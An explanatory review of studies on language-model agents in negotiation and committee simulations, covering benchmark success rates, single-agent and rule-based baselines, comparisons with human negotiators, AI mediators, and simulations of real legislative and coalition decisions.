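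The scoring partly explains this. A party's fallback equals its threshold, so the company gets 55 points if the talks fail and gains from any deal worth more. Even a selfish negotiator would take 56 points if the only alternative were no deal, but it would hold out for more while there was still time. These prompts discourage holding out, which makes agreement more likely regardless of negotiating skill.

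The agreement rate seems to depend largely on how researchers word the prompts. When all six parties in the game were prompted to be greedy, success fell steeply for GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B, though hardly at all for GPT-4o mini. Conflict modes had a similarly large effect on acceptance in AgentMediation.

The cooperative prompts encourage agreement, but they don't determine the package. An agent willing to accept anything above its threshold still has to find a package that enough of the others can accept, and GPT-3.5 usually failed to do so with the same encouragement. The greedy prompts are a poor comparison because they push the agents in the opposite direction. A better comparison would be a neutral prompt that gives each party its points, threshold and fallback without specifying an attitude.

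Agents may agree readily even when given few instructions. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. In one condition, they told the agents little more than to find a division both could accept. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, agreed in 27 of 30 runs. When the researchers read the other three transcripts, they found agreements in two that the program had missed. They suggest that chat models may concede too early because their training rewards agreeable answers, but they did not test this. If nearly every pair agrees, agreement is weak evidence of how well they bargained.

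### What one agent can work out alone

García and colleagues tested whether the company's agent needs to hear from the other five parties. In their single-agent baseline, it gets its usual prompt and opening package, but no other agent speaks. With one call, the agent reasons once and writes its final proposal. With six calls, it revises its reasoning and plans over several rounds before writing the proposal. The program then checks the proposal against all six parties' scores, as in the full game.

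The table shows the percentage of ten runs that ended on an acceptable package. Qwen2.5-32B gave the same answer every time it worked alone, so its solo results are yes or no.

| Version of the game | Scratchpad steps | Model | Six agents talking | One agent, six calls | One agent, one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising | Others' preferences and a plan | GPT-4o mini | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Compromising | Others' preferences and a plan | Qwen2.5-32B | 60 | Yes | Yes |
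| Compromising | All | GPT-4o mini | 70 | 30 | – |
| Compromising | All | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | Yes | – |
| Greedy | All | GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | – |
| Greedy | All | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | No | – |

With the first set of steps, the conversation added nothing to the success rate. García and colleagues conclude that the game does not measure communication or negotiation. They also ran Qwen2.5-32B alone on the three additional games and report that its proposals developed much as they did in the full game. In those games the talking agents succeeded in only 10 to 30 percent of runs, so a similar result without talking is less impressive.

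The conclusion is a little too strong for the data. With the full set of steps, GPT-4o mini succeeded in seven of ten runs with the other agents and three of ten without them, a gap that could be chance but points against the conclusion. The ten solo runs are also weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be. The temperature was zero and a lone agent has no speaking order to vary, so the runs are probably nearly identical, and Qwen2.5-32B's "yes" is in effect one observation.

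Unanimous deals are a further exception. Only one run across all the solo conditions, by GPT-4o mini, satisfied all six parties. Qwen2.5-32B agents that talked to each other did so in three of ten runs with the first set of steps. Conversation may therefore help agents satisfy all six parties, even if they don't need it to satisfy five.

A lone agent can succeed because the shared background reveals so much about what the other parties want. In the SportCo version, which García and colleagues use as an example, the description of the issues mentions that the environmental group fears for the dolphins and that other cities want compensation for lost tourism. A company that would like to pay nothing can see before any negotiation that the cities won't accept this, and can go straight to a middle figure such as $300 million.

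Before any talks, Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each agent to guess every party's favorite option on each issue, based only on its own opening prompt. GPT-4 was right 61 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 42 percent. Random guessing would be right about 27 percent of the time, or 21 percent if "no preference" counts as an answer. GPT-4 often recognized, for example, that the Green Alliance might not care who gets the jobs. The researchers present this as evidence that the model can reason about what others want, which is fair. It also means that, before the talks began, the agents could already infer much of the information they were supposed to discover by talking.

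The company may not even need to guess. Its agent can find the moderate package described earlier, which satisfies everyone except the Green Alliance, by choosing a middle option on every issue. The grant has two middle options, but the smaller one would leave the company with 50 points, below its threshold of 55, so its agent can rule that one out by adding up its own score.

The company's agent may still take the other agents into account. García and colleagues suggest that it either doesn't need the others' information or doesn't use it, but the experiments with greedy parties favor the first explanation. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the company's proposals could end up giving a greedy environmental group more, although the company's instructions had not changed. Talk can affect which deal the company proposes even if the company could reach an acceptable one without it, and it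 can also lead the company away from a good package it has already found.

### Proposals without words

A baseline with no language model shows what simple proposals can achieve. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' version, a program starts with a random package and gives each party a turn to edit it, with the company going last. A party whose score is below its threshold sets issues to its favorite options, starting with the issue it values most, until it reaches the threshold.

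An example with three of the parties shows how this can fail. The starting package has offshore buildings and some environmental harm, but no grant, compensation or union preference.

1. The ministry has 9 points and needs 65. It changes the grant to £1 billion and the environmental option to improvements, which brings it to 74.
2. The neighboring cities have 13 points and need 31. They raise their compensation to £400 million and reach 73.
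3. The company now has 51 points and needs 55. It raises the grant to £2 billion and reaches 66.

The last edit lowers the ministry's score to 48 points, so the ministry vetoes the deal. If the company had cut the compensation instead, it would have reached 74 points and kept the ministry's support, but the cities would have been worse off.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce the original baseline because its code was unavailable and its definition of priority was unclear. In their version, each party goes through the issues in random order. This version did better than the original on all four games, perhaps because parties clash less often when they don't all start with their most important issue. The table compares both baselines with four language models by the percentage of results acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

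| Game | Original rules | New rules | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction game | 37 | 63 | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| First additional game | 46 | 79 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Second additional game | 62 | 68 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Third additional game | 79 | 83 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |

The models beat the new rules in 6 of 16 cases, and in three of those by three points or less. For unanimous deals, the rules did better than every model in every game. The rules scored 47, 70, 58 and 82 percent, while the best of the four models scored 33, 30, 40 and 81 percent.

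These percentages are not strictly comparable. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their rules many times and calculated the share of *distinct* final packages that passed, and the replication did the same. Suppose the rules ended on one acceptable package in 90 runs out of 100 and on each of two unacceptable packages in five runs. The success rate would be 90 percent, but only a third of the distinct packages would pass. The share of distinct packages can also overstate the success rate. Counting runs, as for the language models, would fix this with almost no extra work.

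The rules still involve communication. Each party knows only its own points, but its edits reveal something about what it wants, and the next party starts from the edited package. The results with the rules show that parties can often reach a deal by exchanging proposals, without arguments, explanations or promises. The lone agent works without exchanging proposals as well.

The proposals still have to make some sense. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to propose a random package on every turn, 10 percent of 120 runs ended on an acceptable package and 3 percent on a unanimous one. Choosing a single package at random would give 7.6 and 1.7 percent. GPT-4's 81 percent therefore reflects reasoning about the game, but much of that reasoning could take place within a single agent.

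### A game that needs a conversation

Researchers can design a game in which agents do badly unless they talk. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a limited supply. Each agent earned points by completing private projects, which needed particular combinations of materials. In each of a game's four rounds, the agents could send up to five messages each before submitting their purchases at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any material, both got nothing for that round.

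The researchers control how far the agents' goals conflict with a ratio:

Compatibility = highest possible joint reward ÷ (first agent's highest reward on its own + second agent's highest reward on its own)

A value of 1 means both agents can have everything they want, while 0.5 means the best joint plan is worth half of what the two would earn if each could ignore the other. The table shows the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned, averaged over pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

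| Compatibility | Without messages (%) | With messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0 | 63.2 |
| 0.8 | 29.0 | 75.3 |
| 1.0 | 56.8 | 87.2 |

Here the conversation clearly contributes to the result. Yao and colleagues also kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone when it saw both agents' projects, so the remaining losses aren't due to scenarios being too hard. But some of the benefit of talking is simple coordination. Messages help even when the agents' goals are fully compatible, because there may be several good plans and they have to choose the same one.

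In another test, the researchers showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked. Their share of the possible reward rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent, but they found the best joint plan no more often, in about half of the rounds. They had trouble improving on an early plan and keeping to their agreements. A model judge found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7 percent of the rounds in which they ordered too much. Most parties in the construction game can't show this kind of failure, because only the company acts on what the agents have discussed.

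Agents can also talk at length and end up with a deal that needed no discussion. In the standard version of Albayaydh and Zhao's division task, one agent values each unit of good A at 2 and each unit of good B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. Their joint value reaches its maximum of 400 if each takes all of the good it prefers, and is 300, or 75 percent of the maximum, if they split both goods in half. In free conversation, Llama-3.1-8B agents reached agreements worth 75 percent of the maximum on average, and agents using the larger Llama 4 Scout reached 76 percent. Fixed message formats raised these averages to between 76 and 84 percent.

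The pairs may not all have split the goods evenly. A 60–40 split is worth 80 percent if each agent gets more of the good it prefers and 70 percent if each gets less, so a mixture of the two could also average 75 percent. Either way, the agents agreed almost every time and missed most of the gain from trading.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 and 40 to the others. With both models, the bidder who valued the item most won in all 30 runs. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 every time, but Llama-3.1-8B's was exactly 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. Checking only who won would miss this difference between the models.

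### A change of game

The models rank in a different order on different games, which suggests that the success rate does not measure a general ability to negotiate. In the table of baselines, Qwen2.5-72B comes first on two games and GPT-4 on the other two, while Mistral-Small is a close third on one game and last on another.

Each result comes from 20 runs, so some of these changes mean little. Qwen2.5-72B's lead over GPT-4 on the construction game is less than one run, and the original scoring script was more lenient toward GPT-4. Other differences are too large to dismiss. Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini by 25 points on the construction game but never succeeded on the third additional game, where GPT-4o mini succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 80 percent of runs on the first additional game and 30 percent on the second. In three of the six pairings of models, the same model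 won on every game. GPT-4 beat both GPT-4o mini and Mistral-Small, and Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o mini. GPT-4's lead over Mistral-Small on the construction game was only one point.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues looked for properties of the games that might explain this, such as the share of options worth zero points and the overlap between the parties' preferences, but found the games fairly similar. The third additional game has the most zeros and 35 unanimous packages, about three times as many as the construction game, so it should be the easiest. Mistral-Small's complete failure there remains unexplained.

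The same model can get different results on the same game when different teams run it. On the third additional game, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55 percent of Carrasco Pollo and colleagues' 20 runs, but in only one of García and colleagues' ten. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the two teams used different prompts and corrections to the code. In nine of García and colleagues' ten runs, the company proposed an acceptable package at some point, so the model could find a deal but usually did not end on one.

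A high success rate on one game therefore supports only the claim that this model, with these prompts, handles this game well. Someone choosing a model to represent a hospital's pharmacists would learn more from a consistent lead across several different games than from a high score on one.

### A change of partner

Most experiments use copies of one model for every party, so the score measures how a group of identical negotiators performs. A company's AI agent would probably negotiate with other models, and a model that does well with its own copies may do better or worse with different models.

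In the construction game, replacing some of the GPT-4 agents with GPT-3.5 lowered success, most of all when GPT-3.5 played the company. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the other agents sometimes adopted the weaker agents' unacceptable proposals. The GPT-3.5 agents could also score fewer points than GPT-4 agents in the same roles. A real committee member represented by a weaker model might be worse off and not know why.

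Mixed groups sometimes do better than groups of identical models. When goals conflicted strongly in Yao and colleagues' game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 percent of the possible reward, compared with 68.2 percent for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 63.7 percent for two copies of Claude. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when interests clash. When goals were fully compatible, the weaker partner mattered more, and GPT-5 mini earned less with Qwen 3.5 Flash (87.4 percent) than with a copy of itself (94.0 percent).

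The two results are hard to compare because GPT-3.5 was much weaker than GPT-4 and often failed at basic arithmetic. But both show that a model's score with its own copies doesn't predict how it will do with another model. A fair test would put each model in every role and vary its partners.

### Newer models

The construction game's main criterion is no longer difficult to meet. Two DeepSeek reasoning models from January 2025 succeeded in at least 90 percent of runs, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues describe the game as very close to solved. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably reach the maximum score, but that score would be weak evidence of their ability to negotiate, since GPT-4o mini could do nearly as well on its own.

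Negotiating could make more difference to unanimous deals, since even the better of the two models missed them in about a third of runs. But neither replication tested a reasoning model playing the company without the other parties. If it could find unanimous packages alone, its success would again come from reading the background well. A solo run would need only one call to the model, compared with 26 for a full run.

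Deal rates are also near their ceiling in simpler negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied two-party bargaining in supply chains. Its agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gains, but they took almost three rounds, where ideally rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. After subtracting the cost of delay, the agents kept 66.2 percent of the gains, compared with 96.4 percent for the ideal bargainers. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents, including some of the leading models, on price negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose limits and strategy the researchers knew. The leading models almost always closed a deal but differed in how much of the gain they captured, how well they used clues and how accurately they judged the other side. For strong models, deal quality is now a more useful measure than deal rate.

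### Tests that would depend on the talking

The games can be made harder, but a game can be hard for a model without requiring any conversation. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-4 help them add a seventh party and a sixth issue to the construction game, which raised the number of packages from 720 to 2,880. About 7 percent were acceptable, nearly the same share as before, and GPT-4 succeeded in 63 percent of 80 runs, with unanimous deals in 18 percent. Raising the thresholds has a similar effect. The second additional game was hard for GPT-4o mini, which succeeded in only 15 percent of runs, but the wordless rules succeeded in 68 percent.

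Researchers could address the problem more directly by removing hints in the background about what other parties want, or by giving the parties unexpected preferences, as in the test for memorized exercises suggested earlier. The company could then learn the union's preferences only from the union. This would make the simulation less realistic, since people on real committees know roughly what a union or a pharmacist is likely to want.

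García and colleagues also recommend letting the agents vote. This would give the other five parties some power, but would not be enough on its own. Agents prompted to favor any acceptable deal would also vote for a lone agent's proposal if they added up their points correctly. Votes matter more if a party may reject a package above its threshold because it expects to get a better one.

In any game, controls without communication would help show whether the outcome comes from the negotiating. Researchers could run each scenario with one agent alone, then with agents that exchange only proposals, then with full conversation. Comparing the first two results would show the value of exchanging proposals, and comparing the last two would show the value of language. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) takes a related approach with a tournament in which language models compete against rule-based,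 search, optimization and learned negotiators.

A designer can do part of this check on paper. In the drug committee with invented points, one of the two acceptable packages has a middle option on every issue: voluntary consultation, one new post and monitoring by the committee. Consultation has two middle options, so an outsider who always chose the middle would pick an acceptable package half the time without asking anyone.

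If the pharmacist's threshold rises by one point, only the other package is left, and splitting the difference on every issue no longer works. The committee has to discover that the physician will accept mandatory consultation in exchange for control of evaluation, and the shared background doesn't mention that trade.

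## Whether simulated parties behave as people do

A committee of people might find the trade between mandatory consultation and control of evaluation by a different route than agents do, or give up before finding it. Anyone who uses simulated parties as stand-ins for people needs to know how alike the two are, and likeness can mean three things:

- **Naturalness:** the transcript sounds as if people had spoken it.
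- **Process:** the parties make concessions, get angry, hold out and walk away about as often as people do, and at similar points in the talks.
- **Outcome:** over many runs, the simulated committee reaches the same kinds of deals as real groups and fails about as often.

A simulation can match human behavior in one respect but not in others. The agent playing the physician might defend medical autonomy in a fluent, irritated speech and then abandon that position one turn later. Simulated committees might choose voluntary consultation as often as real ones do, but reach it by meeting halfway on every issue, where real members would concede some issues to win others.

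### Ratings of naturalness

Volunteers rated ProMediate's conversations highly, with both averages above 4 out of 5, but they rated only naturalness. Liu and colleagues defined a 5 as "indistinguishable from human conversation" in the rating guidelines, but also told raters at the outset that an AI agent generated the text. The raters scored short excerpts without a human conversation to compare them with, so they relied on their own idea of how people talk in such meetings. The excerpts were also too short to show whether a party's concession fits what it said an hour earlier.

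Liu and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 to play the parties because it seemed the most human-like. Another language model, o4-mini, judged the comparison and rated Claude's responses 25 to 70 percent more natural than those of three OpenAI models, including o4-mini itself.

Expert raters can apply a stricter test. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) had agents play members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and asked experts how believable the results were. An expert will notice a senator who argues out of character, but a believable debate can still end in a vote the real committee would never have taken. The persona test in SoCRATES checks whether agents follow an instruction to be reactive, not whether they then behave as reactive people do.

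### The same dispute between people and between models

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, directly compared people and agents in the same negotiation. They started from 248 conversations in KODIS, a collection of disputes that online participants had role-played. In the role-play, the buyer has paid $75 for a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a terminally ill nephew and received the wrong one. The seller denies having promised the Bryant jersey. Each has posted a hostile review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies.

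The researchers then had four language models play both sides, 250 times each, with personality descriptions drawn from the same distribution as the participants'.

| Who played both sides | Average rounds | Disputes in which someone walked away | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
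| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

A different model comes closest to people in each column. Claude matched the human gap in scores almost exactly but never walked away, while more than half of Gemini's disputes ended with someone leaving. The predicted failure rate for such disputes could be almost anything from zero to about half, depending on which model a researcher used.

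Kwon and colleagues also compared how people and models argued. They sorted statements into types such as proposals, threats and appeals to rules, and Claude's mix was by far the closest to the human one. All four models expressed more anger than people did, with GPT-4.1 the closest to the human level. On a scale where people averaged 0.29, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.47 and Claude about 0.65. People also differed more from one conversation to the next than the models did.

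Some of the extra anger may come from how it was measured. A small language model rated the anger in each remark, and agents tend to name their feelings outright. In one transcript, the buyer's agent opens by saying it feels very upset, and the remark scores 0.93. An equally angry person might turn curt or sarcastic, which a program could easily miss. The human data have a weakness too, because the participants were acting out a dispute over a jersey that none of them had bought.

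*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a second study of the same dispute, tested whether personality has the same effects in agents as in people. No personality trait predicted how many points people won, but more agreeable agents won fewer points in all three models tested (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash). People high in neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and strong negative emotion, were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the models reproduced this link.

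The models also differed in which side did better. After accounting for personality, human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. With Claude, buyers led by about 24 points, but with GPT-4o mini, sellers led by about 34. A company that used GPT-4o mini to prepare for such disputes would conclude that sellers have the advantage, the opposite of the human result.

These results are a reason for caution about instructions such as "accommodating" and "competing". An agent may apply a one-word description as a rule on every turn, whereas temperament is only one of many influences on a person. The large differences between conflict modes in ProMediate and AgentMediation could therefore exaggerate how much temperament matters on a real committee. However, the comparison between people and agents is not quite equivalent, because the participants filled in a questionnaire about their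 personalities while the agents were told what personality to have. People told to act agreeable might also exaggerate the trait.

### Similar gains from different bargaining

Three-person bargaining is closer to a committee. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 216 people play a trading game in groups of three, then gave language models the same starting positions. Each player begins with ten chips of each color. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two accept or decline. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90 cents, each blue chip that moves from the first to the second creates 70 cents of value for the two to share. The human players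 kept their gains as real money.

In the three-color version, people captured 59 percent of the highest possible joint gain and GPT-4o captured 62 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse in every version, at 42 to 45 percent. By outcome alone, GPT-4o looks like a good substitute for people.

People and models made quite different proposals. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, and the other players often refused. The models offered more than they asked for, in some cases five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off. The other players, who were copies of the same model, usually accepted. Qian and colleagues also found that the models often traded too early and lacked the chips for a better offer later.

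The similar totals therefore depend on who is playing. When a generous player bargains with its own copies, it gets generous offers back, so the group does well. With a person who asks for more than they give, the same player might lose steadily. The researchers never mixed people and models in one game, so they didn't measure any such loss. Both models date from 2024, and the game allows offers but no conversation. The result still shows why similar total gains are weak evidence that models bargain as people do.

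Committee simulations also leave out much of how people reach agreements. For *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) interviewed frontline negotiators and drew on studies of humanitarian and climate talks. They report that negotiators usually build large agreements through a series of deals between two or a few parties rather than in one discussion, with each deal limiting what the next can contain. The pharmacist might first promise the administrator to ask for only one new post, then use that promise to win the administrator's support on consultation. The main question would then be settled before the full committee met. Agents in the construction game and ProMediate can't talk privately, so those simulations can't test whether an agent would approach the right member first.

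### How often talks end without a deal

One plausible run is not enough to predict what a committee will do. If real committees facing a certain dispute agree about half the time, simulated ones should too. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) uses "sampler" for a model that reproduces this spread of results and "solver" for one that finds the best move. An excellent solver can be a poor sampler, because people misjudge their position, concede late and settle for imperfect deals.

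Andric tested this with simulated talks over trading rules for banks and over emergency electricity cuts. Five agents had up to 15 turns. On each turn, an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or leave, and gave a short reason. A public authority decided any issues still open at the end. The table shows how many of each model's 45 runs ended in agreement.

| What the agents could do in private | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-4.1 |
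|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Use the model's built-in reasoning | 0 | 0 | (has none) |
| Keep short notes on concessions and open issues | 43 | 41 | 32 |

Neither pattern resembles how people negotiate. Andric cites research on negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency invites the affected parties to agree on a rule before adopting it. About a third of those proceedings reach full consensus. The simulated talks differ too much from real rulemaking for that figure to be a target, but no study of comparable human bargaining has found that practically all groups fail or that practically all succeed.

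The notes worked only if the agents wrote them. When the program supplied the same information, the agents still failed to agree. Built-in reasoning changed the course of the talks but not their outcome. In the electricity scenario, DeepSeek's agents with reasoning softened their positions in 93 percent of runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. A researcher who read only a few of these transcripts would see varied, flexible bargaining and might not notice that every run failed.

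One objection is that holding out may have been sensible, since the parties lost nothing if the authority decided. Andric replies that simple programs with textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs under the same rules. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that it was worth having, because the programs concede by design. The effect of the notes is stronger evidence against this objection, because agreement went from almost never to most of the time even though the notes didn't change what the parties stood to gain.

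This finding adds to the doubts about the filter in SoCRATES, where DeepSeek-V3.2 also plays the parties. If this model tends to hold out when it has no notes, some of the disputes that Yun and colleagues kept as hard cases may be easy for people. The parties in SoCRATES write private thoughts and have more turns, so the tendency may be weaker there. Repeating the filter after giving the parties notes would show how many of the 40 disputes remain difficult.

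### AI mediators among real people

Experiments with live groups can show whether an AI mediator helps people. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five people choose a city to host a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the facts, and each member's facts favored a city called Myloria. All the facts together clearly favored another city, Eldoron, which scored 6 to Myloria's 2. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile. The drug committee would face one if only the nurse knew about problems on night shifts and only the pharmacist knew the error rates.

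Some groups had a GPT-4o facilitator that posted a message every 90 seconds and replied when anyone addressed it. It encouraged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of pros and cons. Members shared more information, mainly because the quietest ones participated more. But the groups did not choose Eldoron significantly more often. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants and not professionals, made no significant difference either.

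Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with 138 groups of three that had to pick the best of three job candidates. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly. With a facilitator that wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did, and the result was the same when it wrote privately to each member. The facilitator did not know the right answer. After each message, GPT-5 scored three possible moves from 0 to 100: summarizing the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and arguing for an alternative. The facilitator made the highest-scoring move only if its score was above 70.

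The two experiments differ in the model, the group size, the task and the timing of messages, so it is unclear what caused the different results. Arguing for an alternative is a plausible cause, because it directly counters early agreement on the wrong option, and GPT-4o was not instructed to do this. The measure of success may also have contributed. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain could come from persuading the last dissenter in groups that already had a correct majority.

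Both tasks have a right answer that every member wants to find. But on the drug committee, the physician and the pharmacist want different policies, and more information won't necessarily make them agree. It could even worsen the conflict, for example if most of the errors in the pharmacist's figures turned out to be the physician's own.

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), Hale, Kim and colleagues used the jersey dispute to study mediation where interests do conflict. They asked GPT-4 to read 1,782 disputes between people and rate, after each exchange, how badly the parties needed a mediator. The ratings averaged 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that failed and 3.2 in those that succeeded, so the model detected signs that a dispute was going badly. The researchers also had 106 online raters each compare a remark by the model with one by an untrained human mediator, without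 knowing which was which. The model's remark was chosen by 71 raters and the human's by 35. However, the raters were not involved in the disputes, and the disputants never saw either remark.

The researchers then collected 98 live disputes with an untrained person as mediator. When the mediator spoke, 81 percent ended in agreement, compared with 77 percent when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. They also had GPT-4o mark where it would have stepped in. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11 percent ended without agreement, compared with 29 percent in the other half.

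This is weaker evidence for AI mediators than it seems, because the similarity could reflect how easy the dispute was. In an easy dispute, the person and the model may both stay silent, which counts as perfect similarity, and the dispute ends well without help. A long, bitter dispute gives them many more chances to differ. The link with timing was also not statistically significant. A second measure avoids the problem of shared silence because it covers only disputes in which the human stepped in, and compares the reasons for doing so. This measure was significantly linked to fewer failures, but Hale and colleagues point out that no model mediated between people in either study.

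Preparing one person at a time is easier to test. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to an AI system for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The system's typical error in estimating what the students cared about was 36 percent smaller than the professionals'.

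But the system agreed too readily. Affirming remarks made up 37 percent of its messages, about twice the professionals' share. Afterward, students who worked with the system rated the three issues as slightly more important than before, while those who worked with professionals rated them as less important. Caring more about every issue leaves a negotiator with less to trade. Changes to the prompts cut the share of affirming remarks to 17 percent in a second study. The roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so the students' confidence was never tested.

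### Simulations of real committees

Researchers can test a simulation's outcome directly by comparing it with a real committee's recorded decision. Such simulations would be useful to political scientists because the minutes of closed negotiations may stay secret for 25 years. Arnold, Cross and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Multi Agent Systems*, propose to simulate committees of the European Parliament. Their agents would start from an initial document, then negotiate and vote until they have a final one. The real committees stream their meetings and publish position papers, so researchers can check the intermediate steps as well as the final text. The conference abstract reports no results.

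Coalition talks offer a similar check. In *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024), agents decide whether a given statement will enter the agreement between governing parties, and the researchers compare the decisions with real agreements from several European countries. The structured negotiation made better predictions than a simple classifier that did not simulate any talks. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates coalition talks in Belgium, traces each clause of the simulated agreement to a party's manifesto, and grades the agreement against the one the real parties adopted.

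A high score in such a test can be misleading if most outcomes are easy to predict. Suppose a hospital has records of 50 decisions on new drugs, and its committee approved 40 of them. Someone who predicted approval every time would be right in 80 percent of cases, so a simulation with 80 percent accuracy would do no better. For coalition agreements, a fair baseline might predict that the agreement will include every promise that appears in at least two of the parties' manifestos.

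Running each simulation several times allows a stricter test. The real committee should have approved about 70 percent of the drugs that the simulated committee approves in seven runs out of ten. A simulation that gives the same answer in every run, as most of Andric's did, can't pass this test unless the real decisions were all certain too.

The model's training data may also include the outcome. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses past proposals that include the Artificial Intelligence Act and the European Health Data Space. News outlets worldwide covered the vote on the AI Act, so the training data of a later model probably includes how the parties voted. The model could then assign the right votes to simulated members without inferring them from the members' positions.

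Researchers can check in several ways whether a model is recalling the real outcome instead of simulating the negotiation. The simplest is to use decisions made after the model's training ended, although that leaves few cases for a new model. They can also ask the model for the result without running a simulation. If it answers correctly and in detail, the case is a poor test. A third way is to change a fact that ought to matter, such as the number of seats a party holds. If the simulated outcome stays the same when a party's majority becomes a minority, the model is probably repeating what happened.

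Hindsight can also enter through the prompts. Someone who writes the members' positions after the decision knows which arguments mattered and may leave out the others. Using only documents written before the negotiation avoids this. Arnold and colleagues could do so with the committees' position papers.

The minutes of a hospital's drug committee are usually confidential, so they are unlikely to be in the model's training data, but they are also hard for researchers to get. That may be why the Cencora abstract on simulated drug committees doesn't compare simulated votes with real ones. A hospital could make the comparison itself, using its own past decisions.

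Where no records exist, researchers can combine a few human groups with many simulated ones. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), a paper on methods for negotiation research, describes such a design, which treats model predictions as potentially informative but not interchangeable with human data. For example, ten groups of hospital staff could play the drug committee exercise, followed by several hundred simulated groups. Comparing the two sets of results would show how far off the simulation tends to be, and in which direction. Without the human groups, the simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of the model's behavior but would not show how closely it matches people's.

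### Agents that bargain for real clients

An AI agent that negotiates for a hospital needs to get it a good contract, whether or not the agent behaves like a person. A simulation that uses the same model seems to test this directly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* addresses a firm deciding whether to hand over its purchasing contracts to such an agent. In its supply-chain experiments, more capable models captured more of the available value and were better at avoiding contracts worse than no deal. Stronger models should therefore help real clients too, but their negotiations differ from these experiments in several ways.

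An agent may negotiate with a person instead of another agent. Qian and colleagues warn that people may start to make more aggressive demands once they recognize that an agent is as generous as the models in the trading game. In a classroom exercise reported in *PieArena* (2026), students played the seller and an agent played the buyer, and 92 percent of 89 sessions ended in a deal. The deal rate doesn't show which side got the better price.

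Stakes matter because the client bears the cost of rare failures. Suppose an agent gains $1,000 on each of 98 contracts but signs two bad ones that lose $100,000 each. It has succeeded 98 percent of the time and lost the client $102,000. Benchmarks usually report averages over a few dozen runs, too few to reveal a mistake that happens once in 200. The model has nothing to lose in a benchmark or a real negotiation, so raising the sum in the prompt only changes a number unless the client also sets limits that a program enforces.

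Memory can change the result completely, as the notes in Andric's experiments did. Most simulations cover a single meeting in isolation. A hospital buys from the same suppliers for years, so its agent has to remember what it promised last spring and what the supplier conceded. If negotiators build deals in stages, as those interviewed by Benac and colleagues describe, forgetting an early commitment could undo the later ones. A client should therefore test the agent with the memory system it will use in practice.

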